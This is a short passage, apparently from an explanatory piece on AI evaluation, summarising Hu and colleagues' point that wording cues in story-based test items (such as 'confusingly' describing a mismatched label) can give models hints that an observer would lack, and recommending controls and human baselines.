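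A fair comparison of people and models also has to allow for demands that affect them differently. Hu and colleagues point out that in a written story, every detail seems to be there for a reason. In one test item, the word "confusingly" describes a label that doesn't match the contents, which hints that somebody will be confused even if the story later says she learns the truth. Someone watching the same events would get no such hint. The researchers recommend adding controls for demands like these and measuring how people do on the same items, instead of assuming people would get everything right.
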